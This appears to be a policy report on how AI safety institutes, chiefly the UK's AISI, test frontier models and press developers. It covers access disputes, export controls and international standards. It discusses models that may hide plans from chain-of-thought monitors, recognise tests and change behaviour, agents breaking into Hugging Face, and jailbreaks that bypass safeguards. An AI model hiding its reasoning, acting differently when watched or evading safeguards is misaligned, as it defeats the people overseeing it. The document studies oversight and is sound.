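More trials of the current agent would not show whether the evidence applies to later ones, because the next round of training could produce an agent that hides its plans from the monitor. The institute would want to know what the developer will do during training to prevent that.

### Keeping AI systems open to oversight

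AISI took up this problem in May 2026 in *Loss of Oversight*, by Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues. The paper draws on the research literature and interviews with 25 experts from developers, government, non-profits and universities. It concludes that today's oversight depends on features of current models that are likely to disappear unless someone acts to keep them. Newer methods of oversight are not yet mature enough to make up for the loss.

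The most useful of these features is the chain of thought, the step-by-step text that a model writes as it works on a problem. A monitor can read it and may catch a model planning to cheat. Developers could lose this check by adopting latent reasoning, in which the model reasons in internal numbers that people can't read. They could also make models harder to monitor by letting them store memories as numbers instead of text, or by letting a model's weights keep changing between sessions. Testing is becoming less reliable too. AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* finds that frontier models are increasingly able to recognise a test and change their behaviour. It identifies more than twenty ways in which oversight could get worse.

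Taylor and colleagues ask developers to keep reasoning and memory in text where possible, and to keep logs detailed enough to reproduce and investigate worrying behaviour. They also ask for several kinds of monitoring at once, so that one can catch what another misses.

Their most specific request about training is that developers not train on the most informative and fragile signals. Suppose a developer penalises a model whenever its chain of thought mentions cheating. The model may stop cheating, or it may keep cheating and stop mentioning it, and the developer can no longer tell which by reading the chain of thought. If the developer never trains on the chain of thought, it remains an independent check. The signals a developer holds back should also be unlikely to fail for the same reasons as the ones it trains on.

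Developers should also say which of these features their safety claims depend on and forecast whether those features will last, so that "safety arguments do not silently expire". In the invented case above, the developer would have to declare that its argument depends on readable reasoning and explain why the new agent's reasoning will still be readable.

The study is a forecast based largely on expert judgement, and the experts disagreed about important parts of it, including whether latent reasoning will become dominant and whether watching a model's actions would be enough to prevent harm. The recommendations are the authors' own, and the experts may not endorse all of them. Oversight works fairly well at present. Taylor, giving a personal view, called it "Not great, not terrible" and wrote that people can usually catch AI systems that deliberately misbehave.

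"Where possible" leaves developers a lot of room. A company could agree with the study, keep its models' reasoning in text while that is convenient, and switch to latent reasoning once it gives a rival an advantage. An institute would do better to ask for promises it can check. A developer could agree to tell the institute before training a model that reasons or stores memories in a new way, and to report whether it trained on the chain of thought. It would be more willing to promise this if its competitors did too, which is one reason to seek a common standard.

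### The planned international standards

On 30 November 2026 Andy Burnham told MPs that countries must agree that humans will always keep control of AI systems. According to 10 Downing Street, AISI will publish details of new international standards for discussion before the next G20 meeting in Miami. Burnham hopes governments will then agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety at the G20 summit in Manchester. IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'* gives the dates of the Manchester summit as 27–28 November 2027.

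He proposed four "guardrails":

- AI does what people want, and people can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about the risks they know of and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
- AI benefits the public and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

The first guardrail has the most to do with how developers build models. AISI's oversight study suggests that a standard for it could require, for example, readable reasoning and adequate logs. In October, AISI had also published its view of which technical practices frontier developers most urgently need.

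The prime minister asked companies to work with AISI on the standards, but 10 Downing Street did not announce any commitment from them to adopt the results. Some industry leaders support the general aim. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, said in October that Britain was well placed to help lead work on safety guidelines, according to *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* in The Indian Express. In November, Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposed principles for AI legislation that included risk assessments, audits and independent evaluators.

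Britain intends to seek international agreement before introducing its own AI legislation, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). AISI will therefore probably have to promote the standards for some time without a British law behind them.

Developers agreed to something much vaguer that week. On 4 December, King Charles hosted AI executives at Buckingham Palace to launch ten Dumfries House Principles, which the Ditchley Foundation, a British charity, drafted with the companies' help. LaCasse's *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia signed on. Freedom Bunker's *‘Little Time To Lose’* (2026) reports that the companies agreed to the principles but none formally signed them, and that there is no enforcement or duty to report.

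One principle is that AI should be safe, honest and transparent by design. A developer could endorse that and still adopt latent reasoning by arguing that it is transparent in other ways. The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026) notes that the principles are also not meant to shape future regulation.

Earlier voluntary promises mostly produced documents. Before the Bletchley summit in 2023, the British government encouraged frontier developers to publish their safety policies, according to its *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety*. The following year, 16 companies promised to publish safety frameworks before the next summit, in 2025, and four had done so by the time Buhl and colleagues wrote. An institute can hold a company to a published policy, but the policy doesn't show that the company trained a model differently.

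The American practices of October 2026 for agents that act without instructions are more precise. They cover near-misses as well as incidents and include a structured risk assessment before a training run starts, according to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*. But a company's own leaders decide whether the assessment is good enough. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* reports that members of a NIST consortium commented on the practices.

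AISI could go further in its standards and ask each developer to send an outside reviewer a safety case before every frontier training run, along with a statement of whether the run will train on the model's chain of thought. An institute could easily confirm that the documents had arrived, but it would need access to the training itself to check whether they were true, and developers have so far not given AISI that access.

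## What an institute can do when a developer refuses

A developer can refuse an institute access, or give access and then leave a flaw unfixed. No British law on frontier AI forbids either. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee warned that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee "action when public and company safety assessments differ". An institute that still wants the fix has to put more pressure on the developer, and the stronger measures require powers that other bodies hold. The table lists the options from the mildest to the most forceful.

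| Step | Who can take it | Main cost to the institute | A case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private objection | The testers | Outsiders never learn of a refusal | GPT-5.6's safeguards, summer 2026 |
| Contact with senior management | The institute's directors, or officials above them | It strains everyday relations with the developer's staff | The White House's request to OpenAI, June 2026 |
| Public report | The institute | Developers may share less next time | Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-6 Astra |
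| Advice to ministers | The institute's directors | Ministers decide what to do with it | AISI's letter of 29 November 2026 |
| Conditions on government contracts | Ministers and purchasing departments | Its tests become pass-or-fail exams | A proposal of May 2026 |
| Support for a law | Legislators, with evidence from the institute | It looks like a party to the dispute | The Commons committee's inquiry, autumn 2026 |
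| An order under some other law | A department with legal powers | Developers may hide flaws | The US export-control order of 12 June 2026 |

### Objecting in private

Most disagreements begin between the testers and the developer's safety staff, and probably end there too. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told Parliament in April that AISI's role is to assess safeguards and "suggest mitigations" (Narayan, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence*). A developer can reject a suggestion, or act on it and still leave the institute worried, as when OpenAI released GPT-5.6 with AISI's warning about further jailbreaks in the system card.

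An objection like this loses the institute little goodwill and may be enough to get a frank sentence into the developer's own document. But if AISI had wanted OpenAI to postpone the launch, nobody outside the two organisations would know.

The engineers who receive an institute's report can repair a filter, but they usually can't change a release date. The institute's director may therefore take a serious objection to the chief executive, who can change it. Doing this often would try the chief executive's patience and annoy the safety staff, who are the institute's closest allies in the company.

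The clearest public example of a direct request to a company came from the White House rather than an institute. In late June 2026 it asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6 to a few government-approved partners, according to Gold (2026), in *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*. OpenAI seems to have complied briefly, while objecting that such a process shouldn't become "the long-term default". So a request with no legal force apparently narrowed an early release, a larger effect than any published finding by AISI or CAISI has clearly had. However, the request came about two weeks after the government had forced Anthropic to withdraw two models, so OpenAI had reason to fear more than official disapproval.

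### Publishing a report

An institute can publish its findings on its own if its agreement with the developer allows it. AISI did so for two of the most capable models of 2026, but no developer is known to have changed its model in response.

The UK AI Security Institute published an evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview on its blog on 13 April, six days after Anthropic announced the model. It found continued improvement on individual hacking exercises and significant improvement on simulated multi-step attacks.

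Anthropic had already restricted the model because of its hacking ability, so the report confirmed the company's own warning. Two months later, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public, a version of Mythos with extra safeguards. AISI's tests may have helped shape those safeguards, but Anthropic had its own reasons to add them.

The report had a more visible effect on the British government. Two days after it appeared, the ministers Kendall and Jarvis (2026) warned business leaders in an open letter, *AI cyber threats*, that new models could do hacking work that had previously required rare expertise. In *Government issues open letter to business leaders outlining AI cyber threats* (2026), the trade body techUK linked the warning to AISI's finding that Mythos was much more capable at cyber offence than any model it had tested before. By the end of the month other countries wanted to learn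 from AISI's work, according to Kendall in Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026). Publication can therefore protect likely victims by alerting them, even when it has no effect on the developer.

The Astra report is a better test of whether publishing findings puts pressure on a developer, because its findings were unwelcome. A government spokesperson told LBC that AISI tested the model before release, but AISI published its evaluation of unsanctioned attacks on 28 September, 25 days after OpenAI began the release, when customers were already using Astra. OpenAI may have heard the findings earlier and acted on them privately, but it does not appear to have credited the report with any change to Astra.

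A report on release day would put more pressure on the developer, but it could also tell criminals about a flaw they can still exploit. Researchers who find flaws in ordinary software commonly tell the maker privately and set a date, often 90 days later, when they will publish whether or not the maker has fixed the problem. An institute could write a similar but shorter deadline into its access agreement. The developer would then know from the start that a refusal will become public, and the institute would not have to decide during a dispute whether to disclose it.

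AISI has usually chosen gentler forms of publication. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* showed that protection varied between companies but did not name the systems whose safeguards it compared, so readers could not tell which companies were behind. The report "is not intended to make policy recommendations", according to the science department (DSIT) announcement, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*.

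Naming the developers that refuse access would be a stronger response. In May 2024 the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee asked the next government to do this and to report each developer's reasons. The government did not make this a regular practice. In January 2026 an MP asked whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had given AISI early access to their latest models, as Google DeepMind had done for Gemini 3. Narayan replied that the government did not give "a running commentary" on testing. The spokesperson who mentioned Astra in September departed from that policy. If the government regularly named the developers that cooperated, readers could work out which were missing without an official accusing anyone.

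AISI is restrained because it depends on companies for access to their models and on ministers for its money, and a hostile report could upset both. In *The UK's AI Security Institute*, the journalist Ros Taylor (2026) described the institute as treading "a delicate path" as calls for regulation grew.

### The letter to the prime minister

An institute that reports to ministers can ask them to take up its case. On 29 November 2026 AISI's directors, De Zoete and Burnikell, wrote to Andy Burnham, whose office published the letter the next day, around the time he spoke about it to a committee of MPs. The letter was about the direction of the whole industry, not a complaint that one company had rejected a fix.

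The directors warned that AI could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control it, though they remained "highly uncertain". They wrote that developers increasingly use AI to build their next models, and that the prospect of AI improving itself without human involvement "has come a lot closer in recent months". They also found "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. According to the summary of the letter in UA.News' *British PM to create AI committee*, signs of self-improvement might appear only after it had begun. If so, a government that waits for clear proof will act too late.

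AISI's measurements gave the warning some support. In 2025, AISI found that the length of cyber tasks AI could complete alone was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 the doubling time had fallen below five months, and the strongest models since then were improving faster still, according to ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*. These figures concern hacking, so they are only indirect evidence about how soon AI could do AI research by itself.

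Burnham had spoken to Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind on 28 November, the day before the date on the letter. According to 10 Downing Street, he asked what they were seeing in their research, how much the pace of progress worried them, and what governments should do. He planned to speak to OpenAI's Sam Altman in the following days.

Downing Street did not publish the two men's answers. On 30 November Amodei said that Anthropic would delay the next stage of developing its latest model by six weeks to make it safer, according to WSOC-TV's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point*. Most institutes could not hope to win a delay to development. But the report does not link the delay to Burnham's call, and a company would probably take longer than a weekend to decide on one.

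The letter's effect on the government is easier to see. Burnham quoted it to MPs when he set out his plans for the G20, and he announced a Cabinet committee on AI that he would chair. The Week's *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?* quotes the Financial Times's observation that AI had seemed "largely peripheral" to him in July. A cyberattack also contributed to the change. In the week before the announcement, it had forced Britain's work and pensions ministry to take services offline, and Burnham believed the attackers had used AI. The Week also quotes the journalist Tom Ough, who thought it had taken both the attack and the letter to get Burnham "truly exercised".

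Advice of this kind works best when ministers already have a reason to listen. Once the institute has given it, ministers decide what to do with it. They can publish it, use it for a diplomatic campaign, or ignore it because they want the developer to invest in Britain. AISI also can't send the prime minister a warning every time a company declines to repair a filter.

### Contracts and legislation

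Governments also buy AI, so they could refuse to buy from developers that ignore an institute. On 11 May 2026 the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation urged the Trump administration to screen new frontier models for their ability to help with cyberattacks and weapons, and to withhold government contracts from companies that failed. CNA reported that the rule would apply to companies that spend at least $100 million a year on computing power to train frontier models, or earn at least $500 million a year from AI. CAISI would lead the work on the requirements, and Congress would create a permanent office in the Commerce Department to enforce them.

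The administration did not adopt this plan in the voluntary preview scheme that Trump ordered three weeks later. It isn't clear that any other government has adopted it either.

Contracts are attractive as leverage because a government needs less legal authority to choose its suppliers than to ban a product. But a developer that sells little to the government has little to lose, and refusing to buy deprives the government of a model it may want. CAISI's testers now look for weaknesses and describe them. If their results decided who could sell to the government, they would need a pass mark that could survive a legal challenge, and the science may not be mature enough to set one. Developers would also have more reason to train their models to pass the tests and less reason to show testers anything the tests don't require.

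The US government has already put commercial pressure on a developer, but for a purpose other than safety. The Pentagon classified Anthropic as a supply-chain risk earlier in 2026 after the two disagreed about using AI for mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, according to The AZB's *Anthropic Export Controls*. A government can use its purchasing power to get models with fewer limits as well as safer ones.

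Supporting a law is slower, and an institute inside a ministry can't openly campaign for one that ministers have not proposed, though it can give evidence to people who can. In September 2026 a House of Commons committee asked the AI minister whether voluntary commitments were still enough after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and in November MPs called for statutory powers over access and release. AISI's test results strengthen the case for such powers, but each time legislators cite the results, developers have more reason to think AISI is gathering information for a future regulator. An institute's support for a law also won't put pressure on a developer that wants one. Amodei's November essay, for example, proposed legislation that would include measures to manage the pace of frontier development, according to IBTimes UK.

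### The export-control order of 12 June 2026

In the most forceful step on record, the US Commerce Department used export controls to take two of Anthropic's models off the market. These controls normally restrict goods, software and technical information leaving a country.

Anthropic built Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on the same technology, but intended Fable for the public and Mythos, which had fewer restrictions, for specialised use. Fable's safeguards therefore did much to keep ordinary customers from using Mythos's hacking ability. A researcher at Amazon, a large investor in Anthropic, found a jailbreak that seemed to bypass those safeguards, and Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told the administration about it. Officials then went through what Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, calls a "frenzied process".

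The Commerce Department's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June. The department told the company to suspend access to both models for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) said the letter gave no specific details of the security concern. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* noted that the government did not publish the letter, but a US official confirmed that Commerce had sent it. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) called the order unprecedented.

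Anthropic shut off both models for all customers, Americans included, late that night (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*). The company said this was the only way to ensure it complied. Its other models kept working. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, advised developers and their customers to consider whether they needed ways to check users' nationality. Reddie suggests that the complete shutdown, which extended the effects of an order about foreigners to American businesses, may also have served a political purpose.

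The order's wording would also have covered AISI's British testers, so an American measure meant to make a model safer could stop an allied government from testing it.

On 26 June Commerce allowed a list of American companies and government agencies to use Mythos 5, including their foreign employees and Anthropic's. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that "appropriate safeguards are in place" for these trusted partners. The general public still had no access to Fable. On 30 June Commerce lifted the controls on both models, and Anthropic began restoring access the next day, almost three weeks after the shutdown.

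In return, according to The AZB, Anthropic agreed to do more to find and address security risks, to work with the government on security protocols for these models and future ones, and to notify the government of malicious activity. Commerce kept the right to reimpose the controls if Anthropic broke its commitments or circumstances changed. An unnamed source said Anthropic had also added a safeguard against techniques for bypassing Fable's protections.

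CAISI's role is unclear. The warning came from Amazon, and the order came from Commerce, CAISI's parent department. *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* (Gokkoyun, 2026) quotes Lutnick as saying that Commerce had worked with Anthropic "to analyze and approve Fable 5". CAISI is the department's centre for testing models and may well have done some of the analysis, but Lutnick credited Commerce as a whole. His use of "approve" is also surprising because the preview scheme that Trump had ordered earlier that month was voluntary.

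The best argument for the order is that it worked quickly. The government believed that a widely available product could give attackers dangerous abilities, and within hours the product was unavailable. Congress would have needed at least months to pass a law. The pressure also produced commitments about future models, which an institute that can only give advice would struggle to get. The Commerce Department had some basis for acting, because US export-control law gives it considerable flexibility over technologies with both civilian and military uses.

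Anthropic called the order a probable misunderstanding. It said that the jailbreaks were simple and that other publicly available models had similar weaknesses. AISI's results lend some support to the claim about other models, since AISI had found a universal jailbreak in every system it tested. If a jailbreak were enough to justify a suspension, the government could suspend almost any model. The government may have known something that made Fable's case worse, but outsiders can't check this without the letter or the technical evidence.

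Critics also objected to the choice of law. Reddie points out that the models' weights never left the United States. Foreign customers sent questions to American servers and received answers. The government can call this a "deemed export", which means that showing controlled technology to a foreigner counts as exporting it, even inside the country. Lawyers still dispute whether that idea covers the use of a hosted model. Open-weight models had escaped such restrictions because nobody can contain them after publication, so the controls fell on hosted models, which a developer can still repair.

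An order based on nationality also didn't match the danger. An American criminal could use the same jailbreak, and would have kept access if Anthropic had been able to sort its customers by nationality. In July, the Commons science committee cited the order as evidence that Britain "may not be able to count on its allies" for important technology, according to eWeek's *UK AI Sovereignty Warning Exposes Risk of US Model Dependence*.

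Anthropic wanted the government to have the power to block unsafe deployments, but as part of a statutory process, as Defensemirror.com reported in *Anthropic Calls U.S. Order to Suspend Access to Fable 5* (2026). Hendrix (2026) likewise argued in *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook* that the episode shows companies and the public need a more stable regulatory system. This is the most persuasive criticism, because a company that receives an order without details can't easily fix the problem or show that there isn't one, and other developers can't learn what standard they have to meet.

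### What the order taught developers about sharing flaws

A developer could learn from June to tell the government less, since a report of a jailbreak led to the loss of a flagship product. Or it could draw the opposite lesson and tell the government sooner, because the government heard about the flaw from another company and Anthropic had to explain itself after the order had arrived.

Which lesson is right depends on how likely the government is to find out anyway. Let s be the chance of a suspension if the developer reports a flaw itself. If it stays silent, let h be the chance that somebody else tells the government, and t the chance of a suspension when that happens. Leaving aside its other motives, the developer does better to report the flaw if

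s < h × t

As an invented example, suppose a suspension would cost £200 million, s is 2% and t is 10%. If there is a 40% chance that an outsider reports the flaw, staying silent carries a 4% risk of suspension. The expected cost of silence is then £8 million, compared with £4 million for reporting the flaw, so the developer reports it. If the chance that an outsider finds and reports the flaw is only 10%, the expected cost of silence falls to £2 million and the developer keeps quiet.

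Adding outside testers raises h, which makes honesty the better choice for a developer. An institute can also try to lower s. Its agreement with the developer could state which officials will see a finding and give the developer a fixed time to repair the flaw before the institute passes it on, except when the danger is immediate. CAISI would find it difficult to make this promise convincingly, because it belongs to the department that issued the June order and evaluators from across government may take part in its tests. AISI belongs to a government with much less power over American companies, so a developer might speak more freely to it, but the two institutes have tested models together and a finding could still reach Washington.

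There is little public evidence of which lesson developers learned. Anthropic promised to tell the US government more, but it did so to get its models back. The developers that expanded outside access in the autumn gave it to private evaluators, who can't suspend a product. That is consistent with a new wariness of governments, though the companies gave other reasons.

### The constitutional limit on informal pressure

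American officials who rely on informal pressure also have to consider the First Amendment, which protects speech from government interference. The leading recent case is *National Rifle Association v. Vullo*, which the Supreme Court decided unanimously in 2024. The National Rifle Association (NRA), a gun-rights group, alleged that Maria Vullo, then New York's chief financial regulator, had pressed insurers to stop doing business with it because of its views. It claimed that in one meeting she told executives at the insurance market Lloyd's that she would be less interested in their other breaches of insurance law if they cooperated.

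The Court held that Vullo violated the First Amendment if the NRA's allegations were true. An official may criticise a group and try to persuade others to shun it, but may not use the threat of government power to punish or suppress its speech, even through a third party. The Court was deciding only whether the lawsuit could continue, so it did not rule on whether the allegations were true.

Judges distinguish persuasion from coercion by looking at the official's words and tone, whether the official has regulatory authority, whether the listener took the words as a threat, and whether the official mentioned bad consequences. No single factor is decisive. A listener is less free to ignore a request when the official has more direct power over them.

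An ordinary request from CAISI would pass this test easily. When its testers ask a developer to fix a filter that lets through hacking instructions, they cannot punish a refusal and are not trying to suppress an opinion. CAISI could also publish a critical report, since the government may express its own views.

The White House's June request to OpenAI is harder to classify. At the time, Anthropic's models were under an order that the government could presumably have repeated against OpenAI, so a court might see a threat even if nobody stated one. But *Vullo* would apply only if OpenAI also showed that the government was trying to punish or suppress protected speech. American courts have not settled how far the First Amendment protects what an AI model writes, and a limit on who may use a model's hacking skills looks more like control of a dangerous tool than censorship of a view. Pressure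 to change how a model answers political questions would be much easier to challenge.

*Vullo* doesn't apply to AISI, because the US Constitution does not bind the British government. In the United States, a developer that received an improper threat would have to sue a government whose goodwill and contracts it may want, so many companies would probably comply instead. CAISI's staff can keep their own requests lawful by sticking to technical flaws and not mentioning consequences, but they can't control what the commerce secretary says to the same company.

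## How access is lost or loses its worth

An institute can lose early access if a developer declines to share a model or another government tells the developer to wait. Access can also become less useful if the institute's testers grow reluctant to criticise the companies that let them in, or if the most worrying models come from developers that never agreed to share anything.

### The developer does not share

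The British institute had its first dispute over access within months of opening. Leading developers had agreed at Bletchley to collaborate on safety evaluations, but press reports in 2024 claimed that companies had not given the institute the early access they had promised. In May that year, MPs on the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee took up the complaint in *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)* (2024). According to Rowe's *MPs on AI*, the institute had been unable to get some developers' models for pre-release testing, which was meant to be a focus of its work. The committee considered any such refusal a breach of the Bletchley agreement.

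Some developers did cooperate. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote that the institute had tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release in June 2024 (Jackson, 2024, *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*). But the promise was so vague that a developer could let the institute test a model a week after its release and still claim to have collaborated.

The next known omission was by Anthropic, which had cooperated for two years. On 1 September 2026 it released Claude Mythos 5.1, a model with relaxed safeguards, to approved partners only, without first giving it to AISI. Four weeks earlier, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, had praised Britain's early access. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* described the omission as the first time AISI had been left out of pre-release evaluations of Anthropic's models.

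AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged the gap that month in a letter to the Commons business committee. According to The Indian Express' account of the letter, Anthropic had made clear that no organisation outside the United States had access to Mythos 5.1. De Zoete added that AISI still had early access to some of the world's most capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models* quotes him as saying that AISI's relationships let it test "a range of models that represent industry-wide capability jumps".

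Missing an update such as version 5.1 could matter even if AISI concentrates on large advances, as the modest wording "some" models and "a range" of them may suggest. A small update can change a model's behaviour, and AISI can't know how much this one did without testing it. A government would also particularly want to examine a model with relaxed safeguards and strong hacking skills.

Anthropic did not explain the omission when journalists asked. Its launch announcement said it was coordinating with the US government to widen access to domestic and international partners as soon as possible, according to enikos.gr's *Ο Λευκός Οίκος ζήτησε από τις OpenAI και Anthropic να μην διαθέσουν*. That wording suggests Washington had a say in who got access. Like AISI, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, did not get 5.1, although it had begun testing the older Mythos 5 in September after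 months of talks, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. A rule against sharing the model abroad would explain both cases better than a quarrel between Anthropic and AISI.

Outsiders can look for signs that a developer has stopped sharing. Its system card may no longer mention AISI, its launch announcement may list only domestic partners, or officials who used to talk about all models may start to say "some". None of these proves that the developer refused access, because it may have left a test out of the system card for other reasons, or AISI may have chosen to spend its time elsewhere.

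AISI could ask each developer to tell it, a fixed time before a launch, which models it will not share and why. The agreement could also let AISI publish that a model was withheld, without technical detail. The developer could still refuse to share a model, but AISI would not have to learn of it from a newspaper. Another remedy is to make testing easier for developers. OpenAI and Anthropic have objected that AISI and CAISI do not use standard tests, according to Raconteur's *Inside the UK's AI Security Institute*. If the two institutes agreed on a common set, a developer would have less reason to treat the British tests as a burdensome repeat of the American ones.

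### Another government intervenes

On 24 September 2026 Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give AISI their newest models until the US government had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director. According to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*, a British official confirmed the request to Bloomberg. OpenAI declined to comment.

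A senior American official told Politico that the government wanted to secure US systems before the companies shared the models with partners. This is a reasonable concern when a model is good at finding security flaws, because each organisation that holds it is another place it could leak from. The official also said this had been "our policy with every new frontier model that comes out", which is hard to reconcile with AISI's early test of GPT-6 Astra a few weeks before. American testers may have finished with Astra first, or the policy may have been newer than the official implied.

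Two days before Politico's report, Anthropic had released Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI had released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) cites reports that AISI would not get access to test the new models. AISI can still test a model as any customer can once it is on sale, but it loses the version without safeguards, the inside information, and the chance to get a flaw fixed before the public can exploit it.

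The companies had to choose between disappointing AISI and displeasing the White House, and AISI could offer little to outweigh the risk of displeasing the White House. The US government had already shown what it could do to Anthropic with its export order in June. The European Union also lost its access to Mythos because of that order, only days after Anthropic had offered it, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026).

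Even a short American review can leave AISI too little time to test. Suppose a developer has a nearly finished model 40 days before launch, and American officials test it first for 30 days, the longest preview under the June executive order. AISI then has ten days, which is enough for its automated tests but not for weeks of expert attacks. If both governments test at the same time, AISI has all 40 days.

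The White House reversed its position in October after Narayan lobbied it, according to a Telegraph report summarised in LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests*. On 11 October, Butcher (2026) noted in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* that the Telegraph had reported AISI would again see unreleased models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The next day Narayan confirmed that AISI was evaluating "the latest generation of models, including Gemini 4 Argon".

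Google makes Gemini, but Politico's report of the request named only OpenAI and Anthropic. The test of Argon is therefore weak evidence that AISI regained the access it had lost. Ministers had never confirmed a wider loss, and Narayan did not list the other models.

The length of the interruption is also uncertain. Cavanaugh and Camilleri put it at 17 days, the time between Politico's report and the Telegraph's, but AISI may have lost access before the press found out. The interruption lasted 40 days, counted from the release of Mythos 5.1, if the American request was the reason for that omission. LBC and Butcher reported that it was, but Anthropic has not confirmed it.

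Narayan cautioned that a country that relies on another's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute, a think tank, had gone further when the Mythos 5.1 omission became public, writing that any British AI strategy relying on AISI beyond the next two years "is unserious". The October reversal weakens his argument somewhat, since lobbying worked within weeks. But the administration, which restored access after a few conversations, could withdraw it just as quickly.

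The most direct remedy would be an agreement between the two governments that lets AISI and CAISI test at the same time, or limits how long the American review may take. A British legal right of access would help less, because a developer facing conflicting demands from two governments would probably obey the one that can shut it down. Officials can watch for warning signs, such as a launch limited to American organisations or an offer to another ally that suddenly lapses. The June order gave Britain almost three months' notice that Washington might restrict foreign access.

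Cavanaugh and Camilleri want to make AISI less dependent on early access. They suggest that it help build a British industry of firms that test AI, and take on neglected research such as ways to identify AI agents and trace their actions. This work would give AISI something to offer when it loses access. Other national institutes, including the American one, already use its Inspect software. However, AISI is valuable to those firms and researchers partly because it has seen models that they have not, and its expertise could fade if it were shut out for long.

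### Which models AISI has tested before release

The table lists the main models for which there is public evidence that AISI did or did not test them before release. "Unconfirmed" means that neither the developer nor the government has clearly stated whether AISI did.

| Release | Model | Tested by AISI before release? | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Yes | Anthropic's co-founder |
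| December 2024 | OpenAI o1 | Yes, with the US institute | The institutes' joint report |
| May and August 2025 | Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 | Yes, mainly their safeguards | Anthropic |
| July and August 2025 | ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 | Yes, their biological safeguards | OpenAI |
| November 2025 | Gemini 3 | Unconfirmed by ministers | An MP's question stated that AISI had access |
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | Yes | A minister in the House of Lords |
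| April 2026 | GPT-5.5 | Yes, but AISI could not verify the final safeguards | OpenAI |
| June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | Yes | A minister in the House of Lords |
| June 2026 | Claude Mythos 5 | Unconfirmed | The minister said only "Mythos" |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 | Yes, in several rounds | OpenAI |
| 1 September 2026 | Claude Mythos 5.1 | No | AISI's director |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | Yes | The Cabinet Office and AISI's director |
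| 22 September 2026 | Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna | Unconfirmed | Press reports of the American request |
| Autumn 2026 | Gemini 4 Argon | Unconfirmed; tests were under way by 12 October | The AI minister |

The minister told the House of Lords on 16 June that AISI was one of only a handful of organisations with access to Mythos and Fable before their release. Argon is marked as unconfirmed because Google announced it with restricted access on 30 September (9to5Google, *Google announces Gemini 4 Argon as its new frontier model*, 2026), so some customers may have received it before AISI started work.

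The table is far from complete. In a parliamentary answer in 2026, Narayan said that AISI had tested more than 30 models and that its findings lead to "tangible changes" before deployment. He did not say how many of the tests took place before release, or name the models that had changed. The table also doesn't show how long the testers had or how much they could see, even where it has a "yes".

### The institute softens

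Officials sometimes come to serve the industry they are supposed to watch, which political scientists call capture. AISI is not a regulator, but it has more reason than most regulators to avoid offending companies, because it can't do its main job unless they let it. This can matter even if testers are honest, for example when a manager chooses the milder of two accurate sentences or decides that a finding can wait until the developer has launched its product.

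Confidentiality makes such choices hard to see. In *Introducing the AI Safety Institute*, the institute's founding document, the government promised that the institute would "make its work available to the world". According to Raconteur, by January 2026 the institute had published detailed evaluations of only two named models, o1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and had reported results for 22 others anonymously. Anonymous results inform the public about the industry, but they don't help customers choose between products or penalize the weakest developer.

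Parliament has also struggled to question the institute. Liam Byrne, the chair of the Commons business committee, wrote to de Zoete on 7 September that a meeting requested in July was still unconfirmed after almost two months. Byrne (2026), in *Business and Trade Committee meeting*, called this "not the way we expect public institutions to work together with Parliament". If confidentiality keeps the findings from the public, MPs are among the few people who could check whether AISI has been too lenient with a developer. The slow reply may mean only that the office was busy.

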